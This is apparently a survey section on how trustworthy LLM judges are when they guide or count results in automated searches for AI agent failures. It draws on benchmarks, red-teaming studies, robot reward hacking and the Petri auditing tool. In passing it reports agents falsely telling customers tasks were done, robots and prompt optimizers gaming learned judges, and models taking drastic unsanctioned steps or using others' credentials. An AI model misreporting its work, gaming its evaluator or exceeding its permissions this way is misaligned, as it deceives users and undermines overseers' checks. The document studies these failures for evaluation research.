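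Some apparent false failures occur because the judge and the checker apply different requirements to the agent. Li also gave judges conversations from τ-bench, whose checker looks at the final database. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the conversations that passed the checker. Many of its explanations cited a policy rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent broke this rule often and the GPT-4o agent rarely did, so the judge preferred the GPT-4o agent on retail tasks, even though it did worse there under the checker. If the rule matters to the company, many of the rejected conversations are real failures that the checker missed.

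### Confident reports of success

Advani studied runs in which the agent tells the customer that a task is complete but the benchmark's checker finds that it is not. In 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, this "false success" made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently.

Advani then tested how well five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, could tell false successes from real ones in a sample of 295 conversations. The tests used five prompts and also a version that supplied the benchmark's full task specification. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.64. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for agents that ended the conversation confidently than for agents that admitted they had failed.

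Confident wording is probably only part of the explanation. When Advani removed the closing message, AUROC rose for four of the five judges, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 got above 0.56. Li tested the effect directly by randomly varying whether judges of code patches saw the agent's final message. Across 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, the message changed the acceptance rate for faulty patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Li's judges could inspect the patch itself, so they may have had less reason to rely on the agent's description.

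The labels may also make the judges look worse than they are. Advani had people check how the closing messages were classified, but the pass or fail verdicts came from τ²-bench, whose checker rejects some correct runs. A correct run that the checker rejected would count as a false success, and a judge that correctly passed it would be marked wrong.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in personal apps, and the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54. This result is less informative for a failure search because it measures how well the judge separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted. A judge that flagged both kinds with equal confidence would score 0.5 even though it caught every failure.

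A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than the judges on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But it needed labeled examples from the same domain. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It would have the same problem in a search that keeps generating new domains.

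### Defects that span several turns

Zhang and colleagues examined the judge built into a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns, had people read them in full, and compared the defects those people found with the failures the system reported. In one batch, the system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another, it reported no failures in 100 conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across all batches combined, the system caught about 18% of the defects. This figure is only a rough guide because the batches were small and defects were counted differently across them.

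The system did best on defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and worst on those that require comparing turns. In one test, a customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realized she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To detect the problem, the judge has to connect the allergy with items listed earlier. In another test, the customer says "just confirm my order" after two questions about caffeine, and the agent has to remember which order she means.

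The judge flagged many of these problems, but the system did not use its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The rubric had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone. None of the notes led to a reported failure, because the system's final verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not on the rubric.

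The one-in-five figure therefore measures the whole system more than the judge's ability. Connecting the notes to the verdict would have caught more defects, but it would also have flagged more than half of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many notes were wrong, which anyone running a failure search would need to know. The missing specificity also limits how well the reported defect rate can be corrected.

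### Whether more context, checklists or access to state helps

More context helps when it contains the evidence of the failure. *trajectory-judge* plants six types of fault in the runs of a simulated support desk, and four of them leave the agent's reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these four types of fault, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs equally often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and no fault-free runs.

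The instructions also affected how many failures the model caught. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it caught 138 of the 200. When told to check the steps, it still missed most false statements in the reply. In 50 other runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented statement, such as that it had also canceled a subscription. The judge caught 9 of these, and 8 of the 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher.

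Giving a judge unnecessary information helps little and can make its verdicts worse. In AgentRewardBench, 64.5% of the runs that a GPT-4o mini judge marked as successful had actually succeeded when it was given the final screenshot. This fell to 62.1% when it was also given the accessibility tree. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 blurry ones, at about the same cost.

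Checklists had mixed results. In Advani's τ²-bench test, giving judges five criteria to verify left Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 0.58 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.52. With the full task specification, no judge scored above 0.64. Even with a checklist, a judge may not find the information it needs in the transcript.

A judge can gather more evidence if it has access to the environment. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores the application before deciding. On AndroidWorld, it passed 7.7% of the failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that relied on images. On OSWorld, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. But the exploring judge left about a fifth of the runs undecided. If those count as failures, it rejected 29% of the successful OSWorld runs, slightly more than the 25% for the image-based judge. In a failure search, it would be better to have a person review the undecided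 runs.

### Runs that no search selected

All of these comparisons used runs that researchers collected without regard to the judge's verdict, mostly from ordinary benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many conversations with complicated orders, but they did not look for ones that the judge would misread. A failure search looks for candidates that the judge flags, so the judge may misread far more of its runs.

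The best phone judge wrongly flagged 18 of 492 successful runs, or about 4%, but the rate could be much higher among the candidates a search produces. The phone study's training experiment optimized against a judge, but it rewarded runs that the judge passed, so it encouraged missed failures rather than false alarms.

Even without a search, a judge's error rates can vary from one agent to another. In Li's study, all three judges accepted faulty patches more often from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same issues, with a gap of 21 to 26 percentage points between the top and bottom halves of the 35 agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent's runs do not generally apply to another's. The relevant labels for a failure search are those for a random sample of the runs it produced.

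## Experiments in which a search optimizes against its judge

When a judge's scores guide a search, the judge's mistakes can accumulate in the results. Robot experiments show this most clearly because a simulator records what happened. The evidence from searches for failures is less direct because one study counted failures without checking how many were real, and another checked only outputs that a judge had already flagged.

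### One model guides the search and counts the failures

STELLAR, the search that Sorokin and colleagues built for conversational applications, found on average 2.5 times as many failures as competing methods in the same amount of time, and up to 4.3 times as many. The competitors were random testing, an earlier safety-testing tool called ASTRAL, and a method that systematically covers combinations of request features. In the safety tests, 27% of STELLAR's tests counted as failures for GPT-5-chat and 80% for Mistral 7B, the lowest and highest rates among the models tested.

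GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout. In the safety study, its graded scores guided STELLAR's search, and it also determined which tests counted as failures. It judged the competing methods' results in the same way, but none of those methods used its scores to choose tests. Only STELLAR could therefore steer toward answers that GPT-4o-mini misjudges.

The published counts therefore don't show how large the real gain is. Suppose random testing flags 10 of every 100 tests, 8 of them real failures, while the directed search flags 25 of every 100. The search finds 2.5 times as many real failures as random testing if 20 of those 25 are real, but only 1.5 times as many if 12 are.

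Sorokin and colleagues did validate the judge, but on examples that the search had not selected. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision P and sensitivity Se:

F1 = 2 × P × Se / (P + Se)

GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.79 on 1,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, and 0.71 on 30 generated navigation exchanges that ten people from BMW had rated. If failures are the class to detect, an F1 of 0.79 could mean 79% precision with 79% sensitivity, or 65% precision with perfect sensitivity. Precision on the answers the search favored could be higher or lower than either figure.

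The navigation tests' threshold of 0.75 may also fail a reply merely for being wordy. The score for a reply's wording is a weighted sum of its relevance (0.55), its directness (0.30) and whether it offers a next step (0.15). If the lowest rating for directness counts as zero, a relevant reply with a good follow-up question scores 0.70 and fails. The human raters also agreed least about directness (kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.62 for relevance and 0.69 for the follow-up).

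Some of the failures were clearly real. The researchers grouped the failures they had found in BMW's own assistant and inspected 100 from each group. They showed the resulting nine types to an experienced tester, who considered all nine realistic and had never encountered two of them in earlier testing. But this inspection did not measure what share of the flagged replies were real failures. One of the nine types was a failed call to the application's server, which may have been unrelated to the request.

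### Checking flagged outputs by hand

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares five red-teaming methods for provoking harmful output from four open-weight models, with people checking the flagged outputs. Some of the methods use a judge's scores to produce or select outputs. The others are classed as working without a judge, although the paper describes one of them as also relying on a judge's feedback.

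A judge called StrongREJECT screened all the outputs. People then rated the ones it flagged from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid others to label 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (the paper once gives 6,442, apparently a slip). The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (22%) and 5,205 harmless ones (78%), but swaps the percentages. The counts are probably right, since the paper also notes that outputs became rarer as the harm rating rose. StrongREJECT's precision on the labeled outputs was therefore only about 22%.

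These errors can change which method appears to work best. Researchers usually count a method as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its outputs. In one comparison, the method that scored highest on this measure generates many outputs and selects the one that a judge considers most harmful. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. This adjustment may underrate a method that gets many flags per request, because one of them can be correct even if most are false.

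The clearest sign that the judge's feedback has an effect comes from comparing two versions of the same method, one with the feedback and one without. Each version elicited outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, and a second judge, JailJudge, scored them for harmfulness. Its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless outputs was 0.64 for the version without feedback and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for the version with it. This is suggestive, but it involves only one judge and one model.

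In the study's other results, further optimization did not consistently raise or lower the precision of the flags. People rated only flagged outputs, so the share they rated as harmful measures this precision, and it stayed roughly level as the methods progressed. False flags were common from the beginning, and methods that make thousands of attempts had more chances to collect them.

### The effect of labeling only flagged outputs

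Four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and the study takes its title from this result. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in that sample as harmful, correctly or not, so any judge that shares its errors looks worse than it would on a random sample.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and two judges each flag 90 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones. Their errors overlap heavily:

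| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 900 |
| Outputs the first judge flags | 90 | 90 |
| Outputs the second judge flags | 90 | 90 |
| Outputs both judges flag | 86 | 72 |

On all 1,000 outputs, the second judge has a balanced accuracy of 90%. If people label only the 180 outputs that the first judge flagged, the second judge appears to catch 96% of the harmful ones but pass only 20% of the harmless ones, a balanced accuracy of 58%. The near-chance results could therefore come from judges that do well on ordinary outputs.

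However, the lower figure is the relevant one for cleaning up a list of reported failures. In the example, half of the outputs the first judge flags are real failures. Keeping only the outputs that both judges flag raises precision from 50% to only 54%.

The study also does not measure missed failures. Nobody labeled the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the study cannot show how many of them were harmful, or whether some methods produced more missed failures than others.

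### Robots that learn to satisfy the judge

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a model that scores video of the robot, supplied the reward. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had opened, so the researchers could see what the training had really taught. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17% of runs and failed by opening the wrong one in 14%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

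| Reward during training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise with the simulator's signal is within the margin of error, but training with either learned reward made the robot open the wrong drawer much more often. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training with the simulator's signal.

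Like the training of the phone agent described earlier, this experiment accumulates false passes, whereas a failure search accumulates false failures. The robot results show that optimization can amplify a judge's errors, but the size of the effect may differ in a failure search. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the survey that discusses this experiment, notes that learned judges of robot tasks tend to accept failures rather than reject successes. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), for example, human reviewers confirmed 20 of 21 failure verdicts by a robot's verifier. No search had optimized against that verifier, and with so few cases its true precision could be as low as about 76%.

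Other robot studies found more extreme errors among passes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained with rewards from general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro learned behavior that the model rated as successful but that didn't complete the task. The survey also describes an agent that built its own success detector from 16 practice runs. The detector then marked 699 later runs as successes, and 91% of those verdicts were wrong. The agent stored the verdicts in memory as facts and finished with a score of 4.6%, while two other agents with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

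A judge can also become less sensitive when nothing optimizes against it. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot study mentioned earlier, trained a robot to place a cube in a tray, using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. After training, the judge's acceptance rate for one type of failure rose from 31% to 50%, but accepted failures of this type fell from 5.0% of all runs to 0.9% because the robot failed much less often. The remaining failures more often involved a cube held just below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures and none of 160 in which the cube was above the rim.

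### Predicting which errors will grow

Robometer would have passed an ordinary validation test. On runs from before the drawer training, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85. But most of those failures were easy to recognize because the robot had made little progress. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. A judge can therefore score well overall and still be poor at detecting the errors that a search will collect.

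Luo and colleagues explain the growth of these errors with a standard result about optimization. Suppose training maximizes the reward r but pays a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then reweights each possible run τ as follows:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. In the drawer task, the average reward for all runs was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both became more common, while runs in which little happened became less common.

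In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block, and stacking the wrong cube ruled out stacking the right one. Where Robometer scored wrong stacks higher than right ones, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of runs. In two other arrangements it scored right stacks higher, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Optimizing against an imperfect judge therefore doesn't always amplify its errors. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

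A developer could do a similar check before a failure search by running a random sample of candidates, labeling them by hand, and comparing the fitness scores of true failures with those of correct runs that the oracle flags. If the false failures have more extreme scores, the search will probably favor them. Suppose the search minimizes a score that averages 0.4 for true failures and 0.3 for false ones, with little variation within each group. With β = 0.1, the formula boosts false failures about 2.7 times (exp(0.1/0.1)) as much as true ones. In the two-region model from earlier, that would lower precision from 33% to about 16%. An evolutionary search does not follow the formula exactly, so the check can indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

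Luo and colleagues used their explanation to repair the reward. After each run, they moved every object the instruction had not named back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score the new versions. The robot could no longer earn reward by opening the wrong drawer. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator whose state the researchers can edit. An agent's test environment often allows such edits, so a failure search could also remove irrelevant details before the judge scores a run.

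The intensity of the search matters as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models optimized against a learned reward. They used a second, fixed reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, which allowed them to measure the true objective at every stage. The true objective first improved and then got worse, whether they used reinforcement learning or simply picked the highest-scoring of many outputs. For the second method, they fitted the curve

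R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the true reward, d measures the distance from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. A failure search that reports only its most extreme cases could pass a similar peak, after which a larger budget produces worse examples. That peak is hard to locate in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of reward model training data.

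### Separate judges and ensembles

One obvious remedy is to guide the search with one judge and count failures with another. Sorokin and colleagues could have done this with little extra work, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80 on the same safety examples, slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. A recount would show whether STELLAR's advantage depends on the judge that guided it. But if both judges wrongly mark the same answers as failures, the recount would still include them.

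The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this is a serious risk. Three of the four judges had an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% on the balanced sample, but only 17% to 30% on outputs that all the other judges had gotten wrong. On several types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Their averaged scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either. The choice of outputs probably exaggerates how often these judges share errors in general, but a second judge in a failure search would face a similarly selected list.

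Ensembles have worked better in driving simulation, where the members can differ more fundamentally. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane. The researchers reran each reported failure five times in each simulator the search had not used and counted it as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 47% of the failures from searches with one simulator were valid. When a search evaluated every road in two simulators at once, 70% were valid.

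Most of this improvement may come from confirming failures rather than guiding the search differently. An older method, which searches in each of two simulators separately and then keeps only the failures that occur in both, reached 65%. Searches with a single simulator had lower validity but found more failures in total, so they did not always find fewer valid ones. The choice of simulators mattered a great deal. With one pair, 99% of failures were valid for one driving system but only 25% for another.

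For an agent that changes a database, the most useful second oracle may be a program that inspects the final state, because it is less likely to repeat a judge's misreading of the conversation. The judge could still provide the graded scores that guide the search. Luo and colleagues separated the two roles this way, optimizing against camera images and counting outcomes from the simulator's state. A state check would not help with failures of tone or honesty, so a sample of human labels is safer for those.

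### Requiring several flagged runs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the flags are independent, the earlier formula for repeated tries applies. At the study's overall precision of 22%, at least one of five flags is real 71% of the time, and at least one of ten is real 92% of the time.

This works only if the number of attempts is limited. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. At a false-failure rate of 1%, that would produce about 100 flags on a request that the model always handles safely. The share of attempts that the judge flags is therefore better evidence than the number of flags. Flags on the same request are also unlikely to be independent.

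Repeated runs can also inflate a failure count when the search keeps only the worst result. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reran randomly generated driving tests in five setups. Depending on the setup and the safety requirement, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In one example, two runs started from the same scene, but the car avoided a cyclist in the first and hit him in the second. Keeping the worst of several reruns produced 12 to 888 more reported failures than running each test once, even though the method of choosing tests had not improved.

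Those crashes did happen in the simulator, so they were not oracle errors. But some could not happen on a real road, such as one in which a car swerved for no apparent reason and drove into a building. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) examined such instability in the widely used simulator CARLA. About a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

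A fair comparison between search methods would rerun every reported candidate the same number of times and require the same share of reruns to fail. The original run should not count, because the search selected it for its bad score. This would remove most failures that occurred only once by chance, but also real failures that occur rarely, so a developer looking for rare but serious failures should inspect the original trajectory before discarding the candidate.

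## What working failure-search systems report about their own errors

Some developers of failure-search systems have checked how many of the failures their systems report are real. People confirmed 69% of the reports from one system and 75% from another. Huang and colleagues report 95% for ProbeAgent but do not say who or what classified the failures.

### ToolEmu and the first human checks

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. ToolEmu tests agents without connecting them to real tools. When an agent calls a banking tool, for instance, a language model writes a plausible response. Another language model then reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent did something dangerous. The benchmark has 144 test cases, and by the judge's count even the safest agent failed in 23.9%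 of them.

People who examined the results found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world. A reported failure could be invalid because the judge misread the run, or because the simulated tool did something a real one would not. For example, if a simulated bank sends a payment without the confirmation step that real banks require, an agent may look reckless when a real bank would have stopped the payment. People checking a simulated run therefore have to check the simulation as well as the verdict.

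### How ProbeAgent screens its tests

ProbeAgent, released in November 2026, runs agents in working environments, so its results don't depend on a model simulating the tools correctly. Its main protection against false failures is to check each candidate before the agent sees it. A candidate enters the search only if it passes the two control runs described earlier, its checker's source code has no hidden or external tests, and a separate reviewing agent finds no defect when comparing the instruction with the checker.

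The reviewing agent can read the candidate but not change it. A rejected candidate goes back to the builder, which has five rounds or 30 minutes to produce an acceptable version.

Over 1,451 build rounds, the control runs rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, or 58%. A search that relied only on control runs would have tested agents on all 638. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer was wrong, so some of the 638 may have been sound.

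The defects the reviewer found would distort a failure count in different ways. The last column below is inferred from the type of defect, and one round can have several findings.

| Finding | Rounds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 | Missed failures |
| The checker does not test the requested outcome | 323 | Either kind of error |
| The checker imposes an unstated requirement | 255 | False failures |
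| The instruction leaves out a necessary rule | 220 | False failures |
| Nobody could follow the instruction as written | 92 | False failures |
| The environment reveals its solution | 51 | Missed failures |

Control runs miss the shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an inactive agent tries them. These runs also don't detect whether the builder has drifted from the original task. In one case, the builder turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task, which could have passed the control runs if its checker and reference solution matched each other.

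### What people found in ProbeAgent's results

Huang and colleagues report that, of 940 failures, 95.0% were classified as coming from the agent's work on the task, 3.1% from the harness (the software that runs the agent) and 1.9% from output formatting. The classification does not show who or what sorted the failures, or whether the checker was right. If the checker expects a wrong answer, an agent that gives the correct one is marked as failing, and the failure looks like an error in its work on the task.

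A manual audit of 20 randomly chosen environments found one with a wrong expected value and five others with an ambiguous output format. For example, some checkers required exact spacing or a field order that the instruction didn't mention. Because the sample was small, the true share of environments with either problem could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

The 30% from this audit and the 1.9% for formatting problems can both be right, because an ambiguous format causes a false failure only when the agent picks a version the checker rejects. But the audit shows that the screening let through the same kind of defect that the reviewer had often caught.

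Other checks support narrower conclusions. The reference solution passed in all nine audited environments that every tested agent had failed, so those tasks were solvable. In 72 environments where a model gives the verdict, scores did not vary across 225 replays of the reference solutions. This is good evidence against random error on those runs, but it does not rule out systematic error, which would repeat in every replay.

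Two people also read 30 failures and judged whether ProbeAgent had described the error correctly. On average, they accepted 90.0% of its descriptions and rejected 83.3% of descriptions taken from similar failures. They did not judge whether each run should have been marked as a failure.

Some failures remain hard to classify even with a good description. The checker rejected one group of 11 submissions because the agent had left a file outside the permitted locations. These are real failures only if the instruction stated that limit.

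Time limits, rather than worse decisions by the agent, may explain part of the difference in failure counts between harnesses. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, one harness timed out on 46% of runs and produced 105 failures. Three others timed out on 12% to 13% of runs and produced 30 to 40 failures each.

### Whether a failure recurs in sibling tasks

ProbeAgent tests whether its explanation of a failure is right by running sibling tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. A language model decides whether the same error occurred in each sibling, and counts it once per sibling even if it appeared in several runs. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, it counts as a general behavior of the agent.

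The search proposed 239 explanations and had the budget to test 119 of them:

| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred. The original failures may still be real, since the agent could have had trouble with one particular calculation, or the siblings could have left out the true cause. A mistake in the original checker would produce the same result, so these cases are worth reading by hand.

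Recurrence is not conclusive either. The same model builds the original task and its siblings, and could put the same unstated requirement in all of them. An error can also recur for reasons unrelated to the proposed cause. If an agent fails to save its work in 20% of runs, whatever the task, then with three runs per sibling the error appears at least once in 49% of siblings. The chance that it appears in at least two of three siblings is then 48%, even though the suspected condition has no effect. Running similar tasks without that condition would show that the error occurs there too.

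### Petri and its human readers

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for worrying behavior such as deception. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates the users and tools, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on several dimensions and flags the most concerning transcripts for the researcher. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models and 111 instructions.

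Anthropic recommends reading transcripts carefully alongside the scores, but its announcement of Petri does not report how many flagged transcripts readers confirmed. People need the transcripts to interpret a flag, because a high score for whistleblowing does not show whether the model had uncovered a crime or misunderstood something innocent. Some models tried to report their organization for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

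The target model may also notice that the scenario is artificial and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) later compared Petri's judge with human ratings of whether the target had said it was being tested. At least one judge had flagged 72 of the initial 352 transcripts, and one of the researchers rated 65 of these on a scale from 1 to 10.

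Petri's default judge scores about 40 dimensions in one call. On one of them, its scores with Claude Opus 5 as the judge model averaged 1.0 point below the human ratings. Asking about one dimension at a time cut the gap to 0.15 points and raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.76 to 0.82. The choice of judge model mattered more. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation with the human ratings of only 0.16 under the default method and 0.25 when it was asked about one dimension at a time.

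The rater could see the judges' scores and explanations, which may have brought the ratings closer together. Nobody rated the 280 unflagged transcripts, so the comparison cannot show how many cases every judge missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had no human ratings for Petri's overall "concerning" score, the one most relevant to a failure search. Two strong judges sometimes disagreed about the components of that score. In one set of audits of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 transcripts a score of at least 5 for following the user against the system's instructions, while Claude Opus 5 gave none of the transcripts more than 4.

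Making the audits more realistic changed which failures they found. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing and no responsible person to contact. That situation did not arise in the realistic audits, and GPT-5.5's concern score fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. An artificial scenario can therefore produce failures that are unlikely in practice and miss likelier ones.

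Rewinding also creates the optimizer's curse, which Ahlqvist and colleagues measured in comparisons of realism. They showed a model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which seemed more realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, the branch selected as most realistic in each audit won 25.8% of the comparisons used to select it, but only 17.6% of held-out comparisons. A search that reports only the branch with the highest concern score is likely to overstate how concerning that branch is for the same reason.

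Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a modified version of Petri that continues real coding sessions. In similar comparisons with real transcripts, a judge preferred these audits 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and audits invented from scratch 29% of the time.

Their judges also answer narrower questions, such as whether an agent used a colleague's credentials after the system rejected its own. Such a verdict is easier to check than a general concern score. But the credentials judge flagged only 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, depending on the agent. If it wrongly flagged 2% of correct runs, about two flags per 100 audits would be false, enough to change which agent looks worst. Lim and Neo also verified their judges by hand.

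### LogicHunter and confirmation by outside developers

The strongest outside check comes from *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which searched for bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents). It reported 40 new bugs, of which the frameworks' developers had confirmed 30 (75%) and fixed 26. The other ten are unconfirmed but not necessarily rejected. The 40 reports have 32 underlying causes, so the count also depends on how a bug is defined.

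LogicHunter generates small programs that use a framework in unusual but permitted ways, each with a check of the expected result. One program added the same fact to a LlamaIndex database twice and checked that it was stored only once, but the database contained two copies. LlamaIndex stored each fact as a list but looked for duplicates as tuples, a different data type, so it never found a match.

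Most failed checks are not bugs. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 distinct failures from the raw results and had two developers label them. Only 28 (2.8%) were real bugs. A GPT-5.2 judge that saw only the test and its error message had 29% precision. LogicHunter's oracle uses a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, but lets it search the documentation, read the source code and run experiments. The oracle averaged 91% precision and 72% sensitivity over five repetitions.

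Those percentages come from few cases. In one typical run, the oracle reported 20 of the 28 real bugs and 2 false ones, so its true precision could be as low as about 72%. The low false-failure rate depends on a rule that four separate investigations must all conclude that the framework is at fault. Without this rule, the oracle reported 24 real bugs and 12 false ones. Requiring repeated agreement removed four of the real bugs but ten of the false ones, which suggests that this oracle's false reports were mostly random.

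LogicHunter's oracle caught 61% of a separate set of 31 bugs that framework developers had already fixed, compared with 70% for the simpler GPT-5.2 judge. Long and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the stronger evidence the oracle requires, which is hard to gather when a bug involves outside services or several steps. LogicHunter also discards every generated test that passes, so it cannot find bugs that its checks fail to expose.

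These figures apply to framework code, where people can often settle a dispute by checking the documentation and source code. They have less to check when the dispute is about whether an agent followed a customer's wishes.

### Errors in systems that optimize prompts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes evaluation failures from months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to raise a score. These systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. Like automated failure searches, they relied on automatic verdicts to decide what to try next, although they were not searching for agent failures. Wahi counts eleven problems, although the catalog has twelve entries, and sorts them into judge bias, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference answers and reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better).

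In one case, an optimizer was revising the prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings in the required format. The scoring software silently entered a 3 for every quality instead. The original judge had been too generous, so a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken prompt as its best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

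Similarly, if a failure search records unreadable judge output as "fail", every candidate that disrupts the judge's formatting would look like an agent failure, and the search would produce more such candidates. Recording unreadable output as "no verdict" avoids this.

In another case, software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant unless the comment contained a particular phrase. A reviewer commented that one contract lacked required tax clauses but didn't use that phrase, so the software labeled the contract compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge marked it wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the faulty label. In a failure search, the agent's correct report would count as a failure, and the search would look for similar contracts.

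### Who checked the reported failures

| System | Oracle | Check performed | Surviving share | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | Judge reading runs with simulated tools | People assessed the identified failures | 68.8% | Most failures with real tools |
| ProbeAgent | Generated task checkers | Unspecified classifier sorted 940 failures | 95.0% called substantive | Whether the checker was right in each case |
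| Petri | Judge scoring many dimensions | One researcher rated 65 flagged transcripts for awareness of testing | Not reported | Overall concern score and unflagged transcripts |
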